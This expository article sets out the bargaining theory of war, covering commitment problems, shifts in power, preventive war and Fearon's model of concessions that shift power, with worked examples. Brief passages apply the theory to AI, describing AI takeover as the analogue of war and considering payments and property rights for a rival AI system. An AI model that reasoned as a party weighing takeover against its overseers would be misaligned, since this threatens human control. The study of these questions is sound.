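# Transfers that shift the balance of power and the commitment problem in bargaining

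## Why two sides fight when a deal would cost less

The bargaining theory of war is the branch of political science that treats fighting as failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as land, money or control of a government, and each can try to take it by force or settle for a share. Theorists study when the sides settle and when they fight. A transfer, or concession, is anything of value that one side gives the other to avoid a fight. Some transfers change each side's odds of winning a later fight. A government that gives its rival a border fort may avoid war this year but face a stronger rival with larger demands next year.

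The theory took its present shape from the mid-1990s onward, largely through the work of the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes the view the theory displaced, which was that states fought because they wanted something and thought victory was worth the losses. Scholars explained a war by finding the motive. But many states with real conflicts of interest never fight each other, so a motive cannot be the whole explanation.

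### The puzzle and the bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars destroy lives and wealth, and that both sides know this beforehand. The two sides could have agreed at the start to whatever settlement a war produces, and kept what the fighting destroyed. Even a winner who thinks the war was worth fighting would have preferred to make the same gains without those losses. A state's expectation of gaining from war therefore doesn't explain why it fought, and neither does the lack of a world government to stop it. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from reaching a deal that would have left both better off. Powell later called this problem the inefficiency puzzle.

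An example shows why there should be a deal that both sides prefer to war. Sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys 20% of the prize. Each side then has a 50% chance of getting 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. Any split that gives A more than 40 and less than 60 leaves both better off than war.

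To put this generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning if the two sides fight. This chance is what "power" means in the model. Let *d* be the share of the prize that war destroys. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A will take any share above the first figure, and B will let A have anything that leaves B more than the second. The divisions that both prefer to fighting, which make up the bargaining range, therefore give A a share

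from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The range is always *d* wide, so the cost of war sets its width and the odds of winning affect only where it lies. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the range moves from 40–60 to 56–76. An equal split, which suited both sides before, now gives A less than it could expect from a war, even if A has become no greedier.

In Fearon's version, each side pays its own cost. Two players can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for it with even odds. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. This range is wider than the one above because war costs $40 in total. Fearon's cost terms also reflect how much each side cares about the prize. If a side has little to gain, the same casualties are a larger cost relative to the stakes, so it will settle for less.

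Now suppose that A starts with only 30 of the 100, at even odds. A expects 40 from a war, so its threat to fight is believable. B can hand over 10 and keep 60, or fight and end up with 40 on average. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* showed that in a one-round bargain B should always concede, however much it must give up, provided that war destroys some of what is at stake and both sides know the odds. A receives exactly what it would have expected from war, and B keeps everything that war would have destroyed. Appeasement would therefore always be the right policy if there were no later rounds and no secrets, and the difficulties all arise when one of those two conditions fails.

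The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon set out. First, there must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, the sides must be risk-neutral, valuing each extra unit of the prize equally, or risk-averse, valuing each extra unit less than the one before. Risk aversion widens the range because it makes an all-or-nothing war less attractive than a sure share. Third, it must be possible to divide the prize finely enough that some division falls inside the range. These assumptions seem mild for the leaders of most states, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception in his attitude to risk.

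Most leaders would rather keep what they have than gamble with it, so the assumption about risk is mild.

A less plausible assumption is that each side is a single rational actor. Real leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while the harm and expense fall on soldiers and taxpayers. Lake and Wan count doubts about rationality as the main challenge to the theory. The simple model also assumes that peace costs nothing, but Powell pointed out that a state which must arm heavily every year to deter its rival may prefer one war to paying for those arms indefinitely.

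The range also doesn't show whether a deal is fair, because it depends only on what each side would get by fighting. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a bargain can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

### Secrets and promises

Fearon gave two main reasons why rational sides fail to reach a deal even if the range always exists. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can hold that side to its promise.

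If each side in the example privately believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each values war at 52, and no division of 100 gives both of them 52. If each puts its chance at 60%, they value war at 48, and a narrow range of deals is still acceptable to both. But two rational sides with the same facts ought to reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from something that one side knows and the other does not. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a better deal. A weak side gains by sounding strong, so its rival discounts whatever it says, and a strong side may have to hide what makes it strong.

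Japan and Russia in 1904 fit this pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war and refused serious compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, an estimate based on much better intelligence. Japanese leaders could not convey this to the Russians, who had no reason to believe a boast about an untested army, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

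A and B may fight even when they agree on the odds of victory, if A does not know how much B minds a war. A must then choose between a modest demand that B will surely accept and a larger one that B might fight over. Unless A greatly fears war, its best demand usually carries some risk of it. B can try to prove its resolve with a costly act such as mobilizing troops, but such acts can themselves make war more likely.

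A commitment problem can arise even when both sides have complete information. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both know this, and without a sheriff, neither has reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot.

Commitment may matter more in the longest conflicts. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, notes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, by which time both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve fairly well. He also points to Britain in 1939, where leaders grew surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it, the opposite of what should happen if ignorance were the only obstacle to a deal. Powell presents this emphasis on commitment as a research bet and accepts that secrets may well explain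 the start of many wars.

Fearon also listed indivisible prizes, such as a throne, as a possible cause of war, but he thought them less important than the other causes. Side payments can often compensate the side that goes without, and Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell took the lottery idea further and concluded that indivisible prizes are actually a commitment problem. A war over a throne is already a costly lottery. If the two sides drew lots at the same odds instead, each would have a 50% chance at an undamaged prize worth 100. That chance is worth 50, while war offers 40. Both sides would therefore do better by drawing lots, but the loser of the draw would hold nothing and could still go to war for an expected 40. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to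 court anyway.

### Three commitment problems

Promises concern the future, so the sides need a way to weigh it against the present. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a unit of the prize next round is worth 0.9 now, a unit in the round after that is worth 0.81, and a unit in every round forever, starting with this one, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, δ can represent either patience or the chance that the next round takes place.

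In the many-round version of the model, a deal to avoid war can depend mostly on promises about later rounds. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on, which after discounting is worth ten full rounds of it today. At even odds, with 20% of the prize lost to the fighting in every round, war today is worth 0.4 × 10, or four full rounds. A rival who wants to buy off the attack can hand over at most one full round today. The rival has to promise the rest for later, when it may be strong enough to refuse.

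Fearon described three situations in which this sort of promise breaks down.

The first is a power shift that comes from outside the bargain, as when one side's economy or army is growing faster than the other's. The rising side would gladly promise not to increase its demands, because the promise would save it from an attack while it is still weak. But once its chance of winning has risen from 50% to 70%, it can demand more, and the declining side will do better to give way than to fight. Foreseeing this, the declining side may start a preventive war, an attack meant to stop the shift while it can still win. Fearon stressed that the declining side may fear the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. German leaders in 1914 had a similar worry about Russia's growing army, though Fearon thought it made them readier to risk war and did not cause the war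 alone. Not every shift is dangerous, and Powell later worked out how large and fast one must be to make peace impossible.

An advantage to striking first can also prevent a deal. Suppose whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Each side then values a surprise attack at 52, and no division of 100 satisfies both. The arithmetic is the same as for the two optimists, but here neither side is mistaken. Both would still prefer an enforceable peace, since they cannot both strike first. Fearon doubted that this mechanism often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

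In the last situation, the two sides bargain over something that itself confers power, so the deal shifts the balance between them. Territory is the usual example, because high ground or a productive province improves the odds of whoever holds it. In 1939 Soviet negotiators asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The islands themselves were worth far less than the losses from a war. Finnish leaders refused largely because they believed Stalin would use the improved position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon claims only that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have led or contributed to the war, and he notes that bluffing also played a part.

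Transfers that shift the balance of power belong to this last kind. They differ from the growth of a rival's economy because the side making the transfer has some control over the shift. It can refuse, or it can choose what to hand over, how much, and in what order. Fearon showed in a 1996 model of bargaining over territory that such concessions need not end in ruin or war.

### What counts as a war

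"War" here means any costly use of force by which one side can try to impose an outcome. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same commitment problem in studies of coups, civil wars and even quarrels within political parties. In one of these studies, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs, and the rich are able to overthrow it during an economic crisis. The majority would like to prevent a coup by offering low taxes. One year of low taxes is not enough, and the majority cannot credibly promise more, because the threat of a coup will end with the crisis and taxes will go back up. So the rich seize power while they can. Rebels are in a similar position in Fearon's work on separatist wars. A temporarily weak government offers them control of their region, but they expect it to take that control back once it recovers.

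More recently, philosophers have applied the model to artificial intelligence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses it to ask whether AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones would fight or settle. The paper counts any large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal as war, whether by one system or by many. In this setting, the equivalent of war is takeover, in which an AI or a group of AIs seizes control from humans. Mohseni broadens the idea further by treating the alternative to a deal as whatever happens when the parties stop cooperating, with or without violence.

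Anyone weighing a transfer has to begin with the shift in power already under way and ask whether it leaves room for any deal. If it does, they need to work out how the transfer itself will change the odds in a fight, and whether the demands that follow will die down or keep growing. That depends partly on whether the rival would stop asking once it had enough. The terms come next, since the same value can take a form that is easy or hard to turn into force. They also need to check evidence from laboratory games and history on whether people behave as the model predicts. Where the rival is an AI system, it is not obvious at the outset which side is gaining power. Once that is settled, they can ask how large a payment would be enough, at what size it becomes dangerous, what form it should take, when to make it, and whether to grant the system rights to own property and make contracts. They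 can judge whether paying is likely to keep the peace only after working through these questions.

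## Testing whether a coming shift in power rules out every deal

Suppose side A is growing stronger and side B weaker, and no agreement between them will change this. A may have a faster-growing economy, be about to finish a new weapon, or be an AI system whose abilities are improving. B can attack now, while its odds are good, or accept whatever A will give it to keep the peace. Whether any deal is possible depends on how the most A can offer compares with what B expects from a war today. The case where a concession itself changes the odds of winning is harder, and it builds on this one.

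### The two-period test

In a simple example, two sides, A and B, bargain over a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and both care about tomorrow as much as today. If they fight today, the winner takes the prize in both periods. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B has an 80% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30% chance tomorrow.

Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5, to B. The most A can give B today to prevent a war is the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow A will have a 70% chance of winning a war over that day's prize, also worth 1. A could then expect 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6, from fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves at most 0.4 for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to B, less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting today, so B attacks.

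If B's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, A could expect 0.4 from a war tomorrow and could leave B as much as 0.6. Peace would then be worth up to 1.6 to B, so a deal would be possible. The break-even point is a fall to 40%.

A expects only 0.3 from the war in the first case, which brings the two sides' total to 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would do better if B took all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, leaving A with 0.4. But A cannot commit to accepting 0.4 tomorrow, when it could get 0.6 by fighting.

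Fearon noticed that B has a commitment problem too. If B could bind itself to fight tomorrow rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack today. But tomorrow B will do better by giving in, so A has no reason to believe B's threat to fight.

Now let *q*₁ be B's chance of winning today, *q*₂ its chance tomorrow, and *c* the cost of war to each side. No deal can hold if

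2*q*₁ − *c* > 1 + *q*₂ + *c*.

This condition is harder to satisfy when the cost of war is higher or B starts out weaker. At a cost of 0.1, A can always buy off a B whose chance of winning today is 60% or less, even if that chance is about to fall to zero, because today's prize is half of everything at stake. In a longer contest, today's prize is a smaller part of the total, so a weak starting position for B does much less to prevent war.

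Peace can still fail when the test leaves room for a deal, because the test uses the most that B could hope to get from peace. In the earlier example, B's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand tomorrow, it will leave B only the 0.4 that B could get by fighting then. Peace is then worth only 1.4 to B, so B attacks. Fearon's model gives the rising side this advantage, so smaller shifts cause war in his model than the test would require. If B's chance is going to fall to somewhere between 40% and 60%, the outcome depends on who will have more bargaining power tomorrow.

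B can have reason to attack even if it doesn't think A is greedy or hostile. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with control of far more of the world's oil, it could have raised the price. American leaders could predict that without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions.

### Powell's inefficiency condition

Powell extended the test in 2004 to contests that go on indefinitely. Let *V* be the present value of every prize from this round onward, discounted by δ. Let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be what A and B can each expect from fighting now, and *a*₁ what A can expect from fighting in the next round. A can hand over this round's prize, worth 1. After that, it can credibly promise only what is left of the future once it has kept as much as it could take by force, or *V* − *a*₁. So B attacks if

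*b*₀ > 1 + δ(*V* − *a*₁).

Today's prize plus the discounted value of all the later ones is just *V*. Using this, and subtracting *a*₀ from both sides, gives the inefficiency condition:

δ*a*₁ − *a*₀ > *V* − (*a*₀ + *b*₀).

The left side is how much more A can take by force after one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties save by not fighting. Peace becomes impossible when the shift in power is larger than these savings. In the two-period example, what A can take by force rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while war would destroy 0.2.

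Powell gave another reading, in which no division can satisfy both sides if what B can take now plus what A will be able to take next round exceeds the total to be divided. In the example, B can take 1.5 and A will be able to take 0.6, which adds up to 2.1, but the total is only 2.

Suppose that war destroys a share *d* of the prize in every round and that A's chance of winning rises once, by Δ. Powell showed that if both sides are very patient, the shift rules out every deal when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys 20% of the prize, A's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 70% isn't enough, because although A will demand more afterward, B does better to concede than to attack. If war destroys only 5%, a rise of just over five points is enough, and if it destroys half, no rise is large enough. The test uses the destruction that leaders expect, so a government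 that expects a short war with little destruction can find a modest shift intolerable.

Patience matters because A can hand over only the current prize at once. If δ is 0.9 and A starts at 50%, the rise has to exceed 33 points instead of 25, since the current prize makes up a larger part of the total. If power isn't shifting, the condition can never hold, so patient rivals always have some way to keep the peace.

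### Coups, civil wars and other cases

The condition applies wherever two sides divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use some wasteful form of power to lock in a share whose size changes over time. In each case, one side is temporarily strong, and its rival has to offer it enough now to keep it from using its power, but most of that offer consists of promises the rival will not keep later.

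In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, a government of the poor can cut taxes to zero but no further, which limits what it can pay the rich before an economic crisis ends. The rich face the same problem when they govern, and they give up power in a crisis to prevent the poor from revolting. The country therefore swings between democracy and dictatorship.

Fearon's model of separatist war works in a similar way. Suppose the government is weak in one round out of ten, and gives the rebels full control of their region when it is weak and nothing when it is strong. With δ at 0.9, rebels facing a weak government can expect peace to bring them the equivalent of 1.9 rounds of control. Permanent independence is worth ten rounds, so a one-in-four chance of winning it through war is worth 2.5 rounds, before subtracting the losses from fighting.

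The same test applies to the advantage of striking first, even though neither side is growing stronger. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, a side that lets its rival strike first lowers its own chance of winning from 65% to 35%. This 30-point shift exceeds the 25-point limit for a war that destroys 20% of the prize.

Powell also applied the idea, more loosely, to a government that fights abroad to stay in office. Suppose the faction in power takes 80% of whatever the country has and the other faction gets 20%. The governing faction has a 40% chance of keeping office if it settles a dispute over territory, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. The country has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. For the country as a whole, any settlement that gives it more than 63% of the territory is better than war. But the governing faction would fight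 even if a settlement gave the country all of the territory, because peace would shift power to its opponents at home, leaving it with an expected 44% of the territory's value, compared with 47% from war.

It is less clear that power between countries often shifts this fast. In his work on preventive war, Powell judged that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admitted that such simple models are hard to fill with realistic numbers. He later added that a threatened side can offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. Elections fit the theory better because a party can lose its majority overnight. Powell thought the evidence was strongest for elections, citing Rui de Figueiredo's work on parties that win office but expect to lose it soon. In American states, fiscal conservatives in a weak political position were more likely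 than secure ones to propose a line-item veto, which would keep restraining spending after they left office.

### Slow shifts that last

Colin Krainin showed in 2017 that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. Powell's condition can miss this risk because it compares each round only with the next. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang also list persistence, size, speed and probability among the features of a shift that make war more likely.

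Suppose war destroys 20% of the prize, δ is 0.95, and the whole stream of prizes is worth 20. A's chance of winning is 30% now and will rise by ten points a round until it reaches 80%. War today is worth 11.2 to B. The shift over the next round alone doesn't rule out a deal, because A could credibly offer B up to 13.9. But after five rounds, when the remaining stream will still be worth 20, A will be able to take 12.8 of it by force. Even if A hands over the entire prize in each of the first five rounds and then keeps only what it could take by force, B gets no more than 10.1, which is less than it can expect from war today, so no peaceful deal is possible.

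B can sometimes delay its attack. If its odds of winning fall only slightly in the first few rounds, it can collect concessions during those rounds and attack before the odds fall steeply. So a long peace while a rival grows does not prove that the shift is safe.

This answers part of Powell's doubt about economic growth, because a change that is trivial in one year can be large over twenty. The answer holds only if leaders care a good deal about the distant future. When δ is 0.9 in the same example, war is worth 5.6 to B and peace could be worth up to 6.2, so a deal is possible again.

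### Paying more today

Everything so far assumes that A can pay B only out of what it has now. Krainin and colleagues compare a rising side to a borrower that is solvent but short of cash, since it will be able to claim a great deal later but cannot spend any of it yet. In the two-period example, A falls short by 0.1. If it borrows slightly more than that from a bank, gives the money to B along with today's prize, and repays the bank tomorrow out of its 0.6, it ends up with nearly 0.5, compared with 0.3 from war.

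The sums could be much larger than this. Krainin and colleagues consider an example with a prize worth 1 a year, a discount factor of 0.95, a war that costs half a year's prize, and a rising side that will have an even chance of winning a war once it has grown. That side could expect about nine years' worth of the prize from a later war and could in principle borrow against all of it.

By assumption, A repays a bank whenever it can, even though it would break a promise to B. The justification is that a country that defaults will find it hard to borrow again, for peace or anything else. B cannot make the loan itself, because A's promise to repay B is no more believable than the promise it replaces. Loans from other states that the war might reach cannot prevent every war either.

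Even an outside lender will not always lend enough. It charges interest, and it may lose its money if A's growth never arrives. The risk of loss makes unlikely but extreme shifts especially dangerous. B wants the same compensation for a small chance of a huge shift as for a near-certain moderate shift of the same expected size, but a lender is much less likely to be repaid in the first case. Krainin and colleagues suggest that this is why a nuclear weapons program would be more likely to provoke an attack than a purchase of conventional arms. Their model also predicts more wars when world interest rates are high. They cite the start of the Great Depression, when American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, but so much else was going wrong in those years that the example is weak evidence.

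Powell noted that foreign aid can serve the same purpose as a loan. Fearon described a different remedy, in which the rising side gives away some of the sources of its new strength. This makes the shift smaller instead of paying the declining side to accept it. Under the old European practice of "compensation," for example, states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals gain too, and sometimes did.

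### Germany and Russia before 1914

Germany's fear of Russia's growing army before the First World War is a standard example of a preventive motive. In Fearon's account, a stronger Russia could have harmed Germany without attacking anyone, by pursuing a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and the Near East, where its interests clashed with Austria's. German and Austrian leaders feared that a pro-Slav policy there would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid being attacked. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat tougher policy, and Russian leaders would have been drawn into pursuing it whatever their wider ambitions. Fearon thought such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

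Historians and political scientists disagree about how much of the war this explains. A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would let Austria act against Serbia. The German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The chancellor worried that France and Britain might think Germany was bluffing and support Russia. A government set on a preventive war would have had no reason to hope that its enemy would back down. On this reading, German leaders had accepted a risk of war, and misjudgments about who was bluffing helped turn that risk into a war.

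Lee puts more weight on military strategy and calls the First World War the main case over which rival theories of power shifts are argued. He argues that the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany would defeat France quickly before turning on Russia, shaped both the preventive motive and the chances for diplomacy. That fits the test well enough, since a plan for quick victory raises what a declining side expects from fighting now. But the test cannot settle the dispute, because it requires the odds and costs that German leaders had in mind, and historians can only guess at those.

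### How such a war can end

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, raised an objection to the whole mechanism. Following the historian Geoffrey Blainey, they hold that an explanation of why a war began should also explain why it ended. If B attacks because A cannot be trusted to keep a deal, the war makes sense as long as it removes one side for good. But of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory. If the two sides could settle while the commitment problem remained, it is hard to see how that problem could have caused the war. Some scholars had therefore concluded that any rational explanation of war must involve information that one side hides from the other.

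Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that fighting can make peace enforceable. In their model, two sides with limited resources bargain before every battle. A deal doesn't end the contest, because either side can keep what it has just gained and still attack. If only one side attacks, only the other risks collapse. Every battle uses up both sides' resources, and if one side collapses, the other takes what remains.

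To deter a surprise attack, each side has to threaten a war long enough to make the attack not worth the risk. But both sides would want to stop fighting as soon as they could. A side considering a surprise attack can therefore expect a short war followed by another settlement, so the risk looks worth taking and peace fails.

As the fighting destroys resources, the sides have less to gain from carrying on and the threats become more believable. At certain points, often when both sides are close to exhaustion, neither gains from attacking again and a settlement holds. By then, both sides may have lost so much that they are worse off than if one of them had given up the entire prize at the start.

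Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war, because the size of the shift depends partly on how the two sides would respond to an attack. Their model covers shifts that come from striking first, though they argue the result has wider implications. When the shift comes from growth, Powell's condition suggests another way for a limited war to end. B could stop fighting once it had destroyed whatever was making A stronger, such as an unfinished weapons plant, because the shift that ruled out a deal would no longer happen.

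## Working out what a concession does to the next round of demands

In the cases so far, power shifted regardless of what the two sides agreed. When they bargain over territory, weapons or seats in a legislature, the agreement itself shifts power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, built a model to test whether a first concession leads to ruin and whether a side that foresees ruin fights at once. In most versions of the model there is no war. Whether one side is ruined depends mainly on how much each transfer changes the odds of winning.

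### The model

Sides 1 and 2 divide a territory of size 1, and side 1 starts with a share *x*₀. Each round, side 1 announces a new division that gives it *x*₁, and side 2 must either tolerate this or fight to reverse it, as with a sudden land grab. If side 2 accepts, both enjoy their shares for that round, and side 1 makes another demand in the next. If side 2 fights, the winner holds the whole territory from then on, and each side suffers a one-time loss of *c*. Both sides know all of this, and both discount the future by δ.

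Side 1's chance of winning, *p*(*x*), depends on the share it held in the previous round. It is zero if side 1 held nothing, one if it held everything, and never falls as the share grows. If side 2 fights at once, side 1 has had no time to turn its latest gain into military strength, so its chance of winning is still *p*(*x*₀). If side 2 accepts, side 1 enters the next round with a chance of *p*(*x*₁). A round therefore lasts as long as it takes to convert new territory into strength.

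Suppose side 2 is risk-neutral. War now is worth (1 − *p*(*x*₀))/(1 − δ) − *c* to it. Accepting gives it 1 − *x*₁ this round, plus the discounted value of whatever follows. What follows can't be worth less than a war next round, because side 2 could always choose to fight then. It can't be worth more either, because side 1 will raise its next demand until side 2 is on the verge of fighting. The largest demand that side 2 will accept therefore satisfies

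(1 − *p*(*x*₀))/(1 − δ) − *c* = (1 − *x*₁) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*₁))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The left side of the equation depends only on the previous division. The right side falls as *x*₁ rises, because a larger demand leaves side 2 with less territory now and worse odds later. At *x*₁ = 0 the right side is larger than the left, and at *x*₁ = 1 it is smaller, unless side 2 is almost beaten already. If *p* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in territory never makes the odds jump, and if the territory can be divided as finely as the players like, then exactly one demand makes the two sides of the equation equal. That demand can be smaller than what side 1 already holds, in which case side 1 has to give up territory.

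Side 1 would rather make this demand than start a war. The two shares add up to 1 in every round, which is all a victor could hold, so the sides lose nothing by putting off a war and save its cost. Side 2 gets only what it could get by fighting, so the whole saving goes to side 1. The same reasoning applies in every later round, so war never happens. Fearon proved that this is the model's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither side ever relies on a threat it would not carry out.

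### Why side 2 gives way to a demand that won't be the last

The simplest case is *p*(*x*) = *x*, where a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The equation then reduces to

*x*₁ = *x*₀ + *c*(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9 and a war cost of 0.5, side 1 gains 0.005 each round. If it starts with half the territory, it holds everything after 100 rounds.

In the first round, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5, to side 2. If it gives way, it has 0.495 of the territory this round and faces a choice next round worth 4.45, or 4.005 after discounting, which also totals 4.5. Refusing would therefore gain it nothing, and if side 1 asked for even slightly less, side 2 would be strictly better off giving way. Appeasement is a best reply even though side 2 knows that new demands are certain and that the last of them will eliminate it.

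The reason is that the losses come late. Side 2 still holds a quarter of the territory after 50 rounds, and by then a round counts for about 0.6% of what the first one did. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, describes the logic of models like this one as front-loading. The early rounds are good enough to make up for the bad ones later, and by the time those arrive, the side giving ground is too weak to gain from fighting.

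The end would come a little before round 100. Once side 2 is down to 0.05, a war is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 = 0 to it, so side 2 does no worse by handing over the rest at once. Fearon expected a nearly beaten state to "go out of business" quietly like this. He also listed states that fought wars they were almost sure to lose, including Denmark against Prussia in the 1860s and Poland against Germany in 1939. He suggested three possible explanations, which the model leaves out: the states may have been protecting a reputation, they may have hoped another power would rescue them, or their leaders may have had different interests from their citizens.

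The commitment problem remains, but here it harms side 2 instead of causing a war. If side 1 could make a binding promise to stop after its first gain, side 2 would keep 0.495 forever, which is worth 4.95. Side 2 gets only 4.5 because side 1 can't bind itself in this way.

The economist Thomas Schelling called taking things a little at a time "salami tactics," and illustrated it with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. In Fearon's model, the tactic works even on a rival who understands it perfectly, because nobody can credibly threaten a war over a small enough slice.

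The fear of later demands makes side 2 more stubborn. If the territory had no effect on the odds, side 1 could take 0.05 in the first round but no more, because side 2 would then fight. When territory brings power, side 1 needs ten rounds to gain as much. Side 2's position is worth 4.5 in both cases, so in this example the link between territory and power changes the pace of side 2's losses but not their total value. A higher cost of war lets side 1 take more each round. At a cost of 1, it takes 0.01 a round and finishes in about half the time. Greater patience reduces the amount, and with δ at 0.99 side 1 takes only 0.00005 a round.

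Demands can also grow because the side making them doesn't know how much its rival will put up with. In Gieczewski's own model, which has this uncertainty, small hidden shocks also affect the rival's willingness each round. Asking for slightly more then carries little risk, because it causes a break only if the rival is close to its limit and a shock lowers its willingness that round. The demands keep growing even though the rival isn't getting weaker, and if the rival cares only about the present round, it eventually walks out. Rising demands can therefore end in quiet surrender or in a fight, depending on whether the concessions weaken the side that makes them.

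### When the demands die down

Now suppose that territory matters less in battle, so that

*p*(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.5*x*

over the middle range. A side with a third of the territory now has a 42% chance of winning instead of 33%. A side with none still has no chance.

With the same patience, cost of war and equal start, side 1's first demand is 0.009, almost twice what it was before. Side 2 will give up more at first because the loss reduces its odds less. But each later demand is about 9% smaller than the one before, and side 1's share approaches 0.6 without ever passing it.

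At 0.6, side 1 has a 55% chance of winning. War is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.5, or 4, to side 2, and so is keeping its 0.4 of the territory forever. If side 1 asked for 0.61, giving way would be worth only 3.945, so side 2 would fight. This makes 0.6 a stable division, at which neither side can extract a further concession by threatening war. For a risk-neutral side 2, a stable division *x*\* satisfies

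*p*(*x*\*) = *x*\* − *c*(1 − δ).

When *p*(*x*) = *x*, no division can satisfy this, which is why the demands in the first example never stop.

The sides also move toward the stable division when they start far from it. If side 1 began with 0.8, it would have only a 65% chance of winning. Side 2 would rather fight than accept 0.2, so side 1 would have to hand back 0.018 in the first round and smaller amounts afterward, as its share approached 0.6.

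The demands die down because side 2 loses territory faster than it loses power. Between the start and the stable division, it gives up a fifth of its territory, while its chance of winning falls by only a tenth, from 50% to 45%. Its remaining territory is small compared with what it could hope to win, so it becomes more willing to fight.

### Offense and defense dominance

Scholars of international relations speak of offense dominance when technology and geography make it easy to attack and take territory, and of defense dominance when they make it hard. They have never agreed on a precise measure. One common measure is how many times the defender's resources an attacker needs to succeed. Fearon used the slope of *p*(*x*) near an equal division. Offense dominates if a small gain in resources changes the odds of winning a lot, and defense dominates if it changes them only a little. Fearon's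 measure leaves out the advantage of striking first, which people often count as part of offense dominance.

As an example of offense dominance, let side 1's chance of winning be *p*(*x*) = 2*x* − 0.5 when its share of the territory, *x*, is between 0.25 and 0.75. Side 1 is certain to lose below that range and certain to win above it. A side with a third of the territory now has only a 17% chance of winning. The table gives side 1's share under each of the three curves, starting from an equal division.

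| Round | *p*(*x*) = *x* | Defense dominance | Offense dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.561 | 0.534 |
| 30 | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.683 |
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |

Offense dominance protects the existing division only for the first few rounds, when side 1 gains most slowly. Each gain improves side 1's odds so much that it can ask for more the next time, and side 2 has lost everything by about round 35. One might have expected the protection to last, because each side would know how much it stood to lose from a small concession.

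On the offense-dominant curve, a division at 0.45 would last if nothing disturbed it, but any small shift away from it would grow. If side 1 starts above 0.45, side 2 disappears. If side 1 starts at 0.4, it has to make one concession after another, even though it makes all the offers. It ends up with 0.05, which side 2 lets it keep because taking the rest would bring losses equal to the land's value. Fearon connected this remnant to a study of surrender by Paul Kecskemeti, who noticed that losing states often kept some bargaining power after their armies were gone.

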